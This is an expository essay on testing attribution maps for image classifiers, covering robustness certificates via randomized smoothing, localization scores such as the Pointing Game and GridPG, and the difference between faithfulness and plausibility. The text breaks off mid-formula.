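# Robustness, localization and faithfulness as tests of explanations for high-stakes use

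## Attribution maps and the three tests applied to them

Pathologists diagnose many diseases by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope, and researchers have trained neural networks to sort images of these slices into two classes. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a 2020 study, the researchers also computed a heatmap for the network's answers. Every pixel received a score between −1 and 1, with red for pixels that counted towards the class and blue for pixels that counted against it. Suppose the network outputs "tumour" rather than "no tumour", and one cluster of cells is bright red. A pathologist who sees this will naturally conclude that the network output "tumour" because of those cells. She will probably also assume that a second scan of the same slide, with slightly different camera noise, would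 give much the same heatmap. If the red cells look malignant to her too, she will trust the answer more.

The heatmap is an attribution map, which scores each input feature (here, each pixel) by how much it contributed to a model's prediction. An attribution method is the procedure that produces such a map from a model and an input. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the pathologist is right on any of these points, so researchers test the maps. Robustness tests check whether a map stays nearly the same when the input changes slightly. Localization tests check whether the high scores fall inside the region that should matter, and faithfulness tests check whether the model's output depends on the marked pixels. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) ran all three tests on the same maps, for twelve attribution methods and five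 image classifiers, and called the combination essential in safety-critical domains.

### How the maps are made

Seven of those twelve methods come up repeatedly in the debate over the tests. Some send a signal backward through the network, some weight its internal activations, and some alter the image and record how the output changes.

The plain gradient is the oldest of the seven. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model. If the score for a class were just $w^T I + b$, a weighted sum of the pixel values in the image $I$, then the size of each weight would measure the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. The map shows their absolute size. A bright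 pixel is therefore one where a tiny change would move the score a lot. This sensitivity is only loosely related to how much the pixel contributed to the score, because if the score has already levelled off, the gradient can be small even at the pixels that raised it.

Guided Backpropagation, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes one rule in the backward pass. It sets the signal to zero at any unit where either the forward activation or the backward signal is negative. Discarding the negative signals gives sharper maps, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). But on a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical, as Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues pointed out in *Grad-CAM* (2016).

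Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, wanted a method that satisfies stated axioms, one of which is that two networks with the same outputs on every input should get the same attributions. Their Integrated Gradients needs a baseline $x'$, an input that is supposed to carry no information, and for images the usual choice is plain black. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image $x$ and accumulates the gradient along the way:

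$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on the baseline. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that in practice 20 to 300 steps approximate the integral to within 5%. Because the integral is multiplied by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, a black pixel gets a score of exactly zero when the baseline is black, however much the model depends on it.

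Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), the method behind the red and blue tissue images, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP redistributes the output score backward, layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it. It follows a conservation principle, which *What is relevant in a text document?* states as the requirement that the relevances in each layer sum to the prediction score. This principle does not determine exactly how to divide the shares, so LRP is a family of rules. The tissue study and the 2025 study both used LRP, but with different rules for the convolutional layers and different constants for the last ones, so good test results for one version do not automatically carry over to the other.

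Grad-CAM works further inside the network. At the last convolutional layer the network holds a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, and each one responds to some kind of visual pattern. Selvaraju and colleagues weight each feature map $A^k$ by $\alpha_k^c$, the average gradient of the score for class $c$ over that grid, then add the grids together and drop whatever is negative:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

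The result for a classic network such as VGG is a 14 × 14 grid, which software stretches to the size of the photograph.

Occlusion needs no access to the network's internals. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square over an image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. A region mattered if hiding it lowered the probability of the correct class. One of their pictures shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The top label stays "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but becomes "tennis ball" when the square hides the dog's face and leaves the ball in view.

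RISE replaces the sliding square with random masks. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of pixel $\lambda$ as the average class score over all masks $M$ that leave it visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_M\left[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\right]$$

RISE draws its masks on a small grid and enlarges them smoothly, partly because masks that switch single pixels on and off can make the classifier's score jump erratically. Anani and colleagues used 6,000 masks on a six-by-six grid and kept each cell with probability 0.1, so their RISE maps summarize how the classifier responds to images that are about nine-tenths hidden.

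These are seven different definitions of "contributed", so they give different pictures. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean that both put the features in the same order). The survey concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting maps is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This is a difficulty for a pathologist who sees only one map for a slide.

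### Input layer and final layer

The layer at which an attribution method is applied matters as much as the choice of method. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) writes the network as two parts, $f = f_{\text{explain}} \circ f_{\text{pre}}$, where $f_{\text{pre}}$ is treated as preprocessing and the attribution method explains only $f_{\text{explain}}$. For a map at the input layer, $f_{\text{pre}}$ does nothing, so the method must explain the whole network, from the pixels to the class score. For a map at the final spatial layer (the last layer that still has a grid layout), $f_{\text{pre}}$ contains all the convolutional layers, so the method explains only the short classification stage that follows.

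Both kinds of map look the same once enlarged. In a 14 × 14 grid stretched over a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, but the features stored in that cell may draw on a much wider area of the image. A red patch in such a map means that the classification stage relied on the features stored at that grid position. Reading it as "the network relied on these pixels" assumes that those features came from the pixels underneath.

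Grad-CAM normally runs at the final layer, while the gradient methods run at the input. Rao and colleagues argue that this makes the usual comparisons unfair, since explaining only part of the network is much easier. When they ran the methods at the same layers, the apparent differences between some of them vanished. Anani and colleagues therefore score their methods at both layers. One of their five classifiers, a vision transformer, has no convolutional grid because it processes the image as 196 separate patches. They arranged these patches into a 14 × 14 square, treated that as the final layer, and left LRP out for this model.

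### Why the tests are proxies

Attribution maps are hard to check because there is normally no correct map to compare them with. A correct map would record what the network relied on for a particular image, and people compute attribution maps because they don't know that. Asking experts to supply it doesn't help. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) observe in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that humans who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. Their paper is about language models, but its definitions apply equally well to images.

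Experts can mark where the object is, but its location can differ from the evidence the classifier used. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car driving on a road. A classifier might well label the image "car" partly because of the road. A map that correctly marks the road then scores lower when it is compared with a box drawn around the car.

Rao and colleagues built a partial exception by assembling several images into a grid and rewiring the network so that each output could depend on only one image. Any score a method gives to the other images for that output is therefore certainly wrong. The test doesn't show which pixels inside the permitted image mattered, and it applies only to the rewired network.

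Usually no one knows which parts of the input the model relied on, so each of the three tests measures something else instead. A robustness test compares the map with maps the same method produces for slightly altered inputs. Stability matters in practice because users tend to assume that an explanation for one input also holds for inputs that look similar to them, and they can make bad decisions if it doesn't (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *What Makes a Good Explanation?*). But a method that returned the same map for every input would also be perfectly stable. A localization test compares the map with a region that someone has grounds to think relevant, so it is only as good as those grounds. Faithfulness tests come closest to measuring what the model relied on, because they remove the highest-scored pixels, run the model again and measure how far its confidence falls. But something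 has to replace the removed pixels, and the model's reaction to the replacement becomes part of the measurement.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. Subhash and colleagues found that some papers refer to robustness as stability, or even as fidelity, a term others use for faithfulness.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two qualities of explanations that people easily confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process (for an attribution map, what the output depends on). An explanation can have one without the other. If the tissue classifier had learned to respond to a staining artefact, a map with red on the malignant-looking cells would be plausible but unfaithful. A map with red on the artefact would seem to make no sense, but it would be more useful because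 it would reveal that the classifier relies on the artefact.

Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation leaves the judge worse off than an obviously broken one. Explanations can also improve people's decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, although every highlight misstates what the model relied on.

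Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines rule out human-provided labels in any evaluation of faithfulness, because such labels reflect what the model *should* do and push the evaluation back towards plausibility. A localization test that uses boxes drawn by people therefore measures plausibility at least in part. Jacovi and Goldberg find robustness among the assumptions that researchers already use to define faithfulness. Under this assumption, if a model reasons similarly about similar inputs that get similar outputs, a faithful explanation should be similar for both. They add that the assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because one counterexample is enough to disprove it, while a proof would have to cover a vast number of input pairs.

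They also stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must lose something and will be wrong somewhere. They ask instead for a way to say that a method is *sufficiently* faithful for a given model, task or region of inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on explanations in a quite different format, still adopts both the 2020 distinction and the view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

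### The claim of the 2025 study

Anani and colleagues measure robustness as %certified, the share of pixels whose label ("important" or "unimportant") provably stays the same under any sufficiently small change to the image. To measure localization, they place several images in a grid and calculate the share of certified-important pixels that fall in the correct cell, a score they call Certified GridPG. To measure faithfulness, they delete the certified-important pixels in order of importance and track the model's confidence. They conclude that the three metrics "complement each other" and call this essential for trustworthy attributions in safety-critical domains.

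That could mean that each test is necessary, because each catches bad maps that the others miss, or that the three together are sufficient, so that a map which passes them all can be relied on when errors are costly. The paper argues for the first reading, and its experiments directly support it, since some of the most stable maps in the study localized no better than chance.

It is much less clear whether the three tests are enough. Anani and colleagues never write that they are, but their abstract says their certified maps are "robust, interpretable, and faithful, enabling reliable use in downstream tasks", and their impact statement names healthcare, law and autonomous driving. A hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system could easily read this as a promise. The evidence behind it consists of 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, which two of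 the classifiers had already labelled with high confidence. Nobody knew independently what the networks relied on for any of these photographs. To show that the three tests suffice, researchers would need to check whether a misleading map can still pass them, using networks whose basis for an answer is known in advance, including some that are right for bad reasons.

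## How the stability of a map is certified

The pathologist in the tissue example assumed that a second scan of the same slide would give much the same heatmap. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed how badly this assumption can fail. They took correctly classified images and looked for tiny changes that would leave the predicted label alone but disrupt the attribution map. For an image $x$ with map $I(x)$, they searched for the change $\delta$ that solves

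$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \ \text{ and an unchanged prediction}$$

Here $D$ measures how much two maps differ. The limit $\epsilon$ applies to every colour value separately, so the altered image looks the same to a person. One version of the attack lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, and another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT (a relative of LRP) all produced very different maps for images that looked identical. Ghorbani and colleagues worried about doctors who use such a map to decide where to take a biopsy. An attacker could move the highlighted area without alerting anyone, because the diagnosis would stay the same.

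One explanation for unstable maps is the shape of the network's decision boundary, which consists of many nearly flat pieces joined at angles. The gradient is perpendicular to the nearest piece, so a small step across a join can sharply turn the gradient and change the map, even though the image stays on the same side of the boundary.

Researchers could test a method's stability by running attacks like these, but a failed attack proves little because a stronger one might succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that stronger attacks repeatedly broke defences for classifiers. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no change to the input within a given distance can alter the output.

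### Certifying a single label

Randomized smoothing, the technique that Cohen and colleagues analysed, works without any knowledge of the network's internals. Take the tissue classifier with its two labels. Add random Gaussian noise to every colour value of the image, run the classifier on the noisy copy, and repeat this many times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that comes up most often:

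$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each value.

Suppose "tumour" comes up with probability $p$. If someone alters the image by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by $\delta$ too. The new cloud overlaps with the old one, so $p$ can only fall so far. In the worst case, the boundary between the two labels is flat and lies at right angles to the shift, so that the cloud moves straight towards "no tumour". Even then, the probability of "tumour" after the shift is

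$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\|\delta\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change (square the change in every colour value, add the squares up and take the root). This probability stays above one half, and "tumour" therefore stays the majority label, as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. That limit is the certified radius. If 90% of noisy copies come out as "tumour", the radius is about $1.28\sigma$, and if only 60% do, it is about $0.25\sigma$.

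Cohen and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight. Knowing only $p$ is not enough to certify a larger radius, because some network with the same $p$ would change its answer just outside the bound.

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling. It first guesses the most common label from a small batch of noisy copies. It then counts how often that label occurs in a larger, separate batch of $n$ copies, and uses the count to compute a lower bound on $p$ that holds with confidence $1-\alpha$. If the lower bound doesn't exceed one half, the procedure abstains. In most of their experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies for the guess and 100,000 for the count, with $\alpha = 0.001$, and each ImageNet picture took 110 seconds.

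The number of copies limits the certified radius even when the network is perfectly stable. If all $n$ copies get the same label, the best provable lower bound on $p$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$, which approaches 1 very slowly as $n$ grows. Certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ takes about 100,000 copies.

More noise gives a larger radius, but the classifier then has to classify very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images, but the smoothed classifier's accuracy on ImageNet still fell from 67% at $\sigma = 0.25$ to 44% at $\sigma = 1$.

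### One label per pixel

An attribution map has a score for each of tens of thousands of pixels, so a certificate for one label is not enough. The same difficulty arises in segmentation, where a network labels each pixel of a picture, for instance as road, car or pedestrian. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) explain in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* why two simple extensions of smoothing fail. If the whole labelled picture counts as one class, a change in a single pixel's label changes the class, so hardly any class gets a majority. If each pixel gets its own certificate and the picture gets the smallest radius among them, the least stable pixel limits the radius for all the others.

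Their solution is to leave the unstable pixels out. They choose a threshold $\tau$ between one half and 1. A pixel keeps its label only if that label occurs with probability above $\tau$ under noise, and otherwise the procedure abstains on it, which they write as $\oslash$. All the remaining pixels then share one radius:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

On full-size photographs of traffic, with $R = 0.17$, the procedure abstained on 11% of pixels and reached 88% accuracy. It typically abstained where two classes meet, such as along the outline of a car.

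Fischer and colleagues state that a certified pixel's output stays the same for every change up to $R$. Their proof supports the slightly weaker claim that the pixel cannot switch to another label within that radius, though it can lose its certificate. The proof relies on the result for classifiers, which keeps the label's probability above one half but not necessarily above $\tau$. For example, a pixel whose label has probability 0.76 just qualifies for a certificate at $\tau = 0.75$. A change of length $R$ could lower that probability to about 0.51, and the procedure would then abstain. At this $\tau$, only a pixel that starts above about 0.91 is sure to keep its certificate throughout the radius. Cohen and colleagues similarly note that an attacker who can't flip a classifier's answer may still force it to abstain.

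### The 2025 recipe

Anani and colleagues apply this procedure to attribution maps by turning each map into a segmentation with two labels. They rank the pixels by score, label the top $K$% as 1 ("important") and label the rest as 0 ("unimportant"). Call this binary map $h^K$. Then they add Gaussian noise to the image, compute the attribution map again from scratch, make it binary, and repeat this $n$ times. Each pixel $i$ ends up with one of three values:

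$$\bar h_i^{\tau,K}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathbb{P}\big(h_i^K(x+\varepsilon) = 1\big) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{if } \mathbb{P}\big(h_i^K(x+\varepsilon) = 0\big) > \tau \\ \oslash & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A pixel that lands in the top $K$% in nearly every noisy copy is therefore certified as important. A pixel that lands there in 60 copies out of 100 gets no label. The robustness score is the share of the map's $N$ pixels that get one:

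$$\%\text{certified}(x) = \frac{\big|\{\, i : \bar h_i^{\tau,K}(x) \ne \oslash \,\}\big|}{N}$$

The default settings are $\sigma = 0.15$, $\tau = 0.75$, $n = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.001$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.75) \approx 0.674$, the radius is $0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10$. The study also reports results for radii of 0.17 and 0.22, which correspond to noise levels of about 0.25 and 0.33 at the same threshold.

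Using 100 copies instead of the 100,000 that Cohen and colleagues used is a compromise to save computation. Certifying a classifier takes one run per noisy copy, but certifying a map means computing a complete attribution map for every copy. With 6,000 masks per map, certifying a single RISE map takes 600,000 runs. Anani and colleagues say they used only 100 images because sampling takes so much computation.

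Making the map binary also discards information. A pixel that barely enters the top half counts the same as the highest-scored pixel in the image. Anani and colleagues recover some of the gradation by certifying the same image at several values of $K$, from 50% down to 5%, and overlaying the results. A pixel certified at 5% appears darker than one certified only at 50%.

### How many copies have to agree

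The threshold of 0.75 applies to the true probability, which sampling can only estimate. For each pixel, the procedure of Fischer and colleagues tests whether the observed count would be too unlikely if the true probability were $\tau$ or less. With 100 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, a pixel needs the same label in at least 89 copies to be certified. A pixel whose label truly holds 80% of the time should be certified at $\tau = 0.75$, but it will reach 89 only about once in eighty attempts. With so few copies, %certified is therefore lower than it would be with unlimited sampling, and some abstentions are due to the sample size rather than the map.

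In the appendix of the 2025 study, Anani and colleagues raised $\tau$ to 0.95, and %certified dropped to zero for every attribution method. This included two methods whose maps hardly changed under noise and had kept their scores at the lower thresholds. No map could have passed, because at that threshold even a pixel that gets the same label in all 100 copies fails the test. A pixel with a true probability of exactly 0.95 would get the same label every time with probability $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$, and the test requires 0.001 or less. Anani and colleagues conclude that a stricter threshold needs more samples. Fischer and colleagues had used 500 copies for $\tau = 0.95$.

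Certifying a map for an image of 224 × 224 pixels requires 50,176 tests, one per pixel. If each test has a 0.1% chance of wrongly issuing a certificate, the map could contain about 50 wrong certificates on average in the worst case. Fischer and colleagues therefore build a correction into their procedure. The Bonferroni correction divides $\alpha$ by the number of tests. The Holm correction starts at the same strict level and relaxes it step by step as pixels pass, so it certifies at least as many pixels. With either correction, the certificates in a map are all valid with confidence $1-\alpha$.

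The correction makes a considerable difference with only 100 copies. The following figures come from the binomial distribution with $\alpha = 0.001$.

| | No correction | Bonferroni, 50,176 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Copies out of 100 that must agree at $\tau = 0.75$ | 89 | 96 |
| Highest $\tau$ at which 100 copies can certify anything | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Largest $R$ with 100 copies and $\sigma = 0.15$ | 0.23 | 0.15 |
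| Copies needed to certify anything at $\tau = 0.95$ | 135 | 346 |

Holm's correction would hardly help here, since its requirement stays at 96 until about 83% of the map has passed. The same arithmetic explains why Fischer and colleagues saw certified accuracy collapse just above a threshold of 0.92 in the segmentation experiments. With 300 copies and pictures of about two million pixels, the highest usable threshold is 0.93.

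Anani and colleagues write that they use the same sampling as Fischer and colleagues, which suggests that they corrected for the number of pixels, but they don't name a correction. Their confidence statement doesn't settle whether they made one. An earlier paper by the same group, *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024), states the guarantee for one pixel at a time: if the smoothed model assigns the pixel a class, that class is certified with confidence $1-\alpha$. The correction matters little to someone looking at a heatmap, who will not care about 50 wrong pixels among 50,000. It matters more for claiming that a whole map is certified with 99.9% confidence, or for comparing %certified between studies, because requiring 96 copies gives lower scores than requiring 89.

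### How small the certified change is

A radius of 0.10 means little without a unit. Image files usually store each colour value as one of 256 grey levels, from 0 to 255, and software often rescales them to run from 0 to 1. Anani and colleagues do not state their scale. If it runs from 0 to 1, one grey level is 1/255. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so brightening all of them by a single level, which nobody could see, is a change of length

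$$\frac{\sqrt{150{,}528}}{255} \approx 1.5$$

This is fifteen times the certified radius. In an ordinary image file, where values change by whole levels, the certificate covers a change of one level in at most about 650 of the 150,528 values. Many ImageNet classifiers also require a further rescaling that stretches the range of values more than fourfold. If the noise were added after that rescaling, the certificate would cover even less.

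So the certificate does not cover the pathologist's second scan. Camera noise with a standard deviation of one grey level produces a change of length 1.5. The attacks that prompted this research are larger. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate theirs with changes of up to 8 levels on the scale from 0 to 255. On an image of this size, changing every value by 8 levels produces a change of length about 12, or 120 times $R$. A certified map may well survive such an attack, but the certificate does not prove that it will, because it covers only changes up to length $R$.

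At $\sigma = 0.15$, the noise on a typical copy has a length of about 58, hundreds of times the certified radius. The guarantee is so small because the noise is spread over 150,528 directions, and an attacker can change the input along just one. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.15 along any single direction, and the proof compares the attacker's change with that figure.

Raising $\sigma$ or $\tau$ enlarges the radius $R$, but neither can enlarge it much in practice. For $R$ to reach 1.5 at $\tau = 0.75$, the noise level $\sigma$ would have to be about 2.3, which is more than twice the distance from black to white and would destroy the picture. Raising $\tau$ requires more copies, and at $\sigma = 0.15$ even 100,000 of them would only bring $R$ to about 0.6.

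### Certificates for the whole map

Earlier certificates covered the map as a whole. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, guarantee that a certain number of the $K$ highest-scored values will still be among the top $K$ after any change up to a length $\rho$. They start from SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. Let $\bar h_{[i]}$ be the $i$-th largest score in the averaged map, with scores between 0 and 1. If

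$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar h_{[i]}\big) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge \bar h_{[2K-i]}$$

then at least $i$ of the top $K$ remain. The condition ensures that no value ranked $2K-i$ or lower can overtake any of the top $i$. Fewer than $K-i$ values lie between rank $K$ and rank $2K-i$. If more than $K-i$ newcomers entered the top $K$, some would have to come from rank $2K-i$ or below, and the original top $i$ would all still be ahead of them.

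This guarantee was of no practical use for ordinary SmoothGrad. With 50 noisy copies, the usual number, sampling error alone required a gap of 0.79 between the two scores on a scale from 0 to 1. With 8,192 copies the error was manageable, but the bounds were still unsatisfactory. Levine and colleagues got useful bounds only when they set the largest values in each gradient map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. Even then, the certified change was small, with $\rho = 0.03$ for pixels from 0 to 1. The 2025 recipe also begins by setting the values to 1 or 0 in this way.

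Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, keep the actual scores and put a bound on the angle between two maps. They draw the noise uniformly from a ball of radius $r$ around the image. When the image moves by up to $\epsilon$, the ball moves too, and only the regions that belong to one ball but not the other can make the averages differ. The cosine similarity between the old and the new smoothed map, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, is therefore at least

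$$T = \frac{\|h(x)\|_2}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|_2^2 + M^2 V_U^2 / V_S^2}}$$

where $h(x)$ is the smoothed map, $M$ is an upper bound on the unsmoothed attributions, $V_S$ is the volume of one ball, and $V_U$ is the volume that lies in exactly one of the two.

Anani and colleagues object that a single number for the whole map is too coarse, which seems right for a pathologist. Even if she knows that 80% of the top pixels will stay in place, she doesn't know whether the red cluster she is looking at is among them. A few unstable pixels can also lower the number for an otherwise stable map. A pixel-level certificate shows which parts she can rely on and leaves the others grey. To do this, it discards the scores themselves, which Wang and Kong's bound keeps.

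### What the certificate leaves out

A method that always highlights the same disc in the centre, regardless of the image or the network, gets a %certified of 100%. The certificate is valid, but the map contains no information about the network.

In the 2025 study, something close to this occurs at the final layer of ResNet-18, one of the five classifiers, where the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation produce nearly the same grid-like patterns whatever the input. Anani and colleagues attribute these patterns to the network's max-pooling. Both methods kept their high scores when the noise increased, while most of the others lost certified pixels. Wang and Kong's bound can be satisfied in a similarly uninformative way. As the radius of the noise grows without limit, the guaranteed similarity approaches 1 because the two balls overlap almost completely and both images get nearly the same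 smoothed map.

A method that produces pure noise can also score well. If it assigns fresh random scores to the pixels on every run and $K = 5\%$, each pixel falls outside the top 5% about 95% of the time. That is well above $\tau = 0.75$, so the true smoothed map labels every pixel as unimportant. Without a correction for the number of pixels, 100 copies would be enough to certify more than 99% of the map. The score is high because %certified includes pixels labelled unimportant. Anani and colleagues plot the two kinds of certified pixel in different shades and note that lowering $K$ shifts certificates from important pixels to unimportant ones. At small values of $K$, the share of pixels certified as important is more useful, and for the random method it would be about zero.

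The guarantee also covers only the smoothed binary map. The ordinary heatmap, computed once on the clean image, remains just as easy to attack. A hospital that wants the protection would have to show its pathologists the certified map with its grey areas. That map summarizes how the network behaves on a hundred noisy versions of the slide, and it may not faithfully describe how the network behaves on the real one.

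The certificate also doesn't cover the prediction. A change within the radius could turn "tumour" into "no tumour" while every certified pixel keeps its label. The noise may also change the prediction. When Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 to a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection, the network classified only about 25 of 1,000 noisy copies correctly. Anani and colleagues use almost four times as much noise, though on different networks and on larger photographs, selected for confident predictions. They don't report how many noisy copies kept the original label. If many did not, part of the certified map describes how the network processes images that it misclassifies. The same noisy copies could also be used to certify the prediction, as Cohen and colleagues do, but the certified prediction would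 be that of the smoothed classifier, so the hospital would have to use that classifier for its diagnoses as well.

A pixel may fail to get a certificate because the attribution method is erratic, or because the network relies on different parts of the image once it contains noise, in which case an accurate map should change. Kiourti and colleagues argue that the usual robustness measures mix up these two causes, because they count two images as similar if the images look alike or have similar pixel values, even if the network responds to them differently. In their measure, a second image counts as similar only if the network's raw score for the predicted class also stays within a set distance of the original score. They train a small generative network for each test image to produce these similar images, then average the distances between their maps and the original map.

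To show that the choice of measure matters, researchers trained a good and a bad version of the same network on each of three datasets. On one of these, a set of chest X-rays, the two versions were 94.5% and 76.5% accurate. A standard sensitivity measure, which compares an image's map with the maps of nearby training images, ranked the attribution methods differently for the two versions. On the X-rays, Guided Backpropagation was the third most robust method for the good network and the least robust for the bad one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both versions.

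A constant order is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new measure uses the plain distance between maps. Unless the maps are first put on a common scale, a method that always gives small scores will rank well on any network. Kiourti and colleagues also allowed the network's score to vary widely in their experiments, which relaxes the condition that distinguishes their measure. Still, their distinction applies to %certified, which depends on the noise and the resulting maps but not on whether the network's output changed. Comparing two methods on the same network doesn't remove the problem, because a method that tracks the network closely will pick up its instability and lose certified pixels, while the fixed disc loses none. A low %certified score is therefore a reason to examine the network as well as the method, for instance by checking how the network's output changes on the same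 noisy copies.

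## What localization scores measure

A method that marks the same disc in the centre of every image gets a perfect %certified, and it also does quite well on a popular localization test. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, call this test the Pointing Game. They take an image that contains a known object, say a dog, compute the map for "dog" and find its highest-scored pixel. They count a hit if that pixel lies on an annotated dog and a miss otherwise. The accuracy for each kind of object is hits divided by attempts, and the final score is the average over all kinds.

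A Pointing Game score means little without the score for always pointing at the centre of the image. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of test photographs, pointing at the centre scored 69.5%, while LRP scored 68.1% on one of the networks. On COCO, which has more crowded scenes, pointing at the centre scored only 27.7%. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report results for difficult images, where the object fills less than a quarter of the image and at least one other kind of object is present. Pointing at the centre scored 42.6% on the difficult images from PASCAL and 19.4% on those from COCO.

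The score also depends on details of the software. Many maps consist of large uniform patches, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie for the highest value. The Quantus library counts a hit if any of them lies on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that picking one of the tied pixels at random removed most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that score whole patches. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, noticed that their benchmark software gave a score of zero to every kind of object missing from a small sample. Grad-CAM scored 48.9% on their first 100 COCO images and 57.1% on the first 1,000, a difference they attribute mainly to this rule.

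The Pointing Game uses one pixel of the map and discards the rest. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, use all of them. Their relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that lies inside the annotated region:

$$\text{Mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{region}} R_p}{\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{image}} R_p}$$

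Here $R_p$ is the score of pixel $p$, and scores must not be negative. A map with the same score everywhere has a mass accuracy equal to the fraction of the image that the region covers. A mass accuracy of 0.6 is therefore no better than chance for an object that fills 60% of the image, but very good for one that fills 5%.

An older measure, intersection over union, keeps only the parts of the map above a threshold, then divides their overlap with the annotated region by the total area the two cover. Arras and colleagues object that a classifier may need only part of an object, yet this measure favours maps that cover all of it, a bias that mass accuracy does not have.

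All three measures still treat the annotated object as the right answer, but a classifier may have relied on something else. Arras and colleagues mention classifiers that fail to recognize a cow on a beach, and others that label an empty green hillside "a herd of sheep". They avoid this problem by using computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface, where the background carries no information. The network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", where only the sphere determines the answer.

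Even in these scenes, the relevant region is based on the question rather than on the network. If the question is how many objects are to the left of a grey cube, the region could be the cube alone or the cube and the objects to be counted. Arras and colleagues found no unique way to define it, so they made three different masks for each of the harder questions.

### A grid of photographs

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele found a way to use real photographs without any annotated regions. In *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021), they arrange photographs from different classes in an $n \times n$ grid and feed the whole grid to the classifier as one image. With $n = 2$, the grid might show a car, a dog, a teapot and a church. They then compute the map for one of the classes, say "car", and measure how much of the positive attribution falls on the photograph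 of the car. This is the Grid Pointing Game, or GridPG. Let $S_j$ be the sum of all the positive pixel scores in cell $j$. The score for the photograph in cell $i$ is

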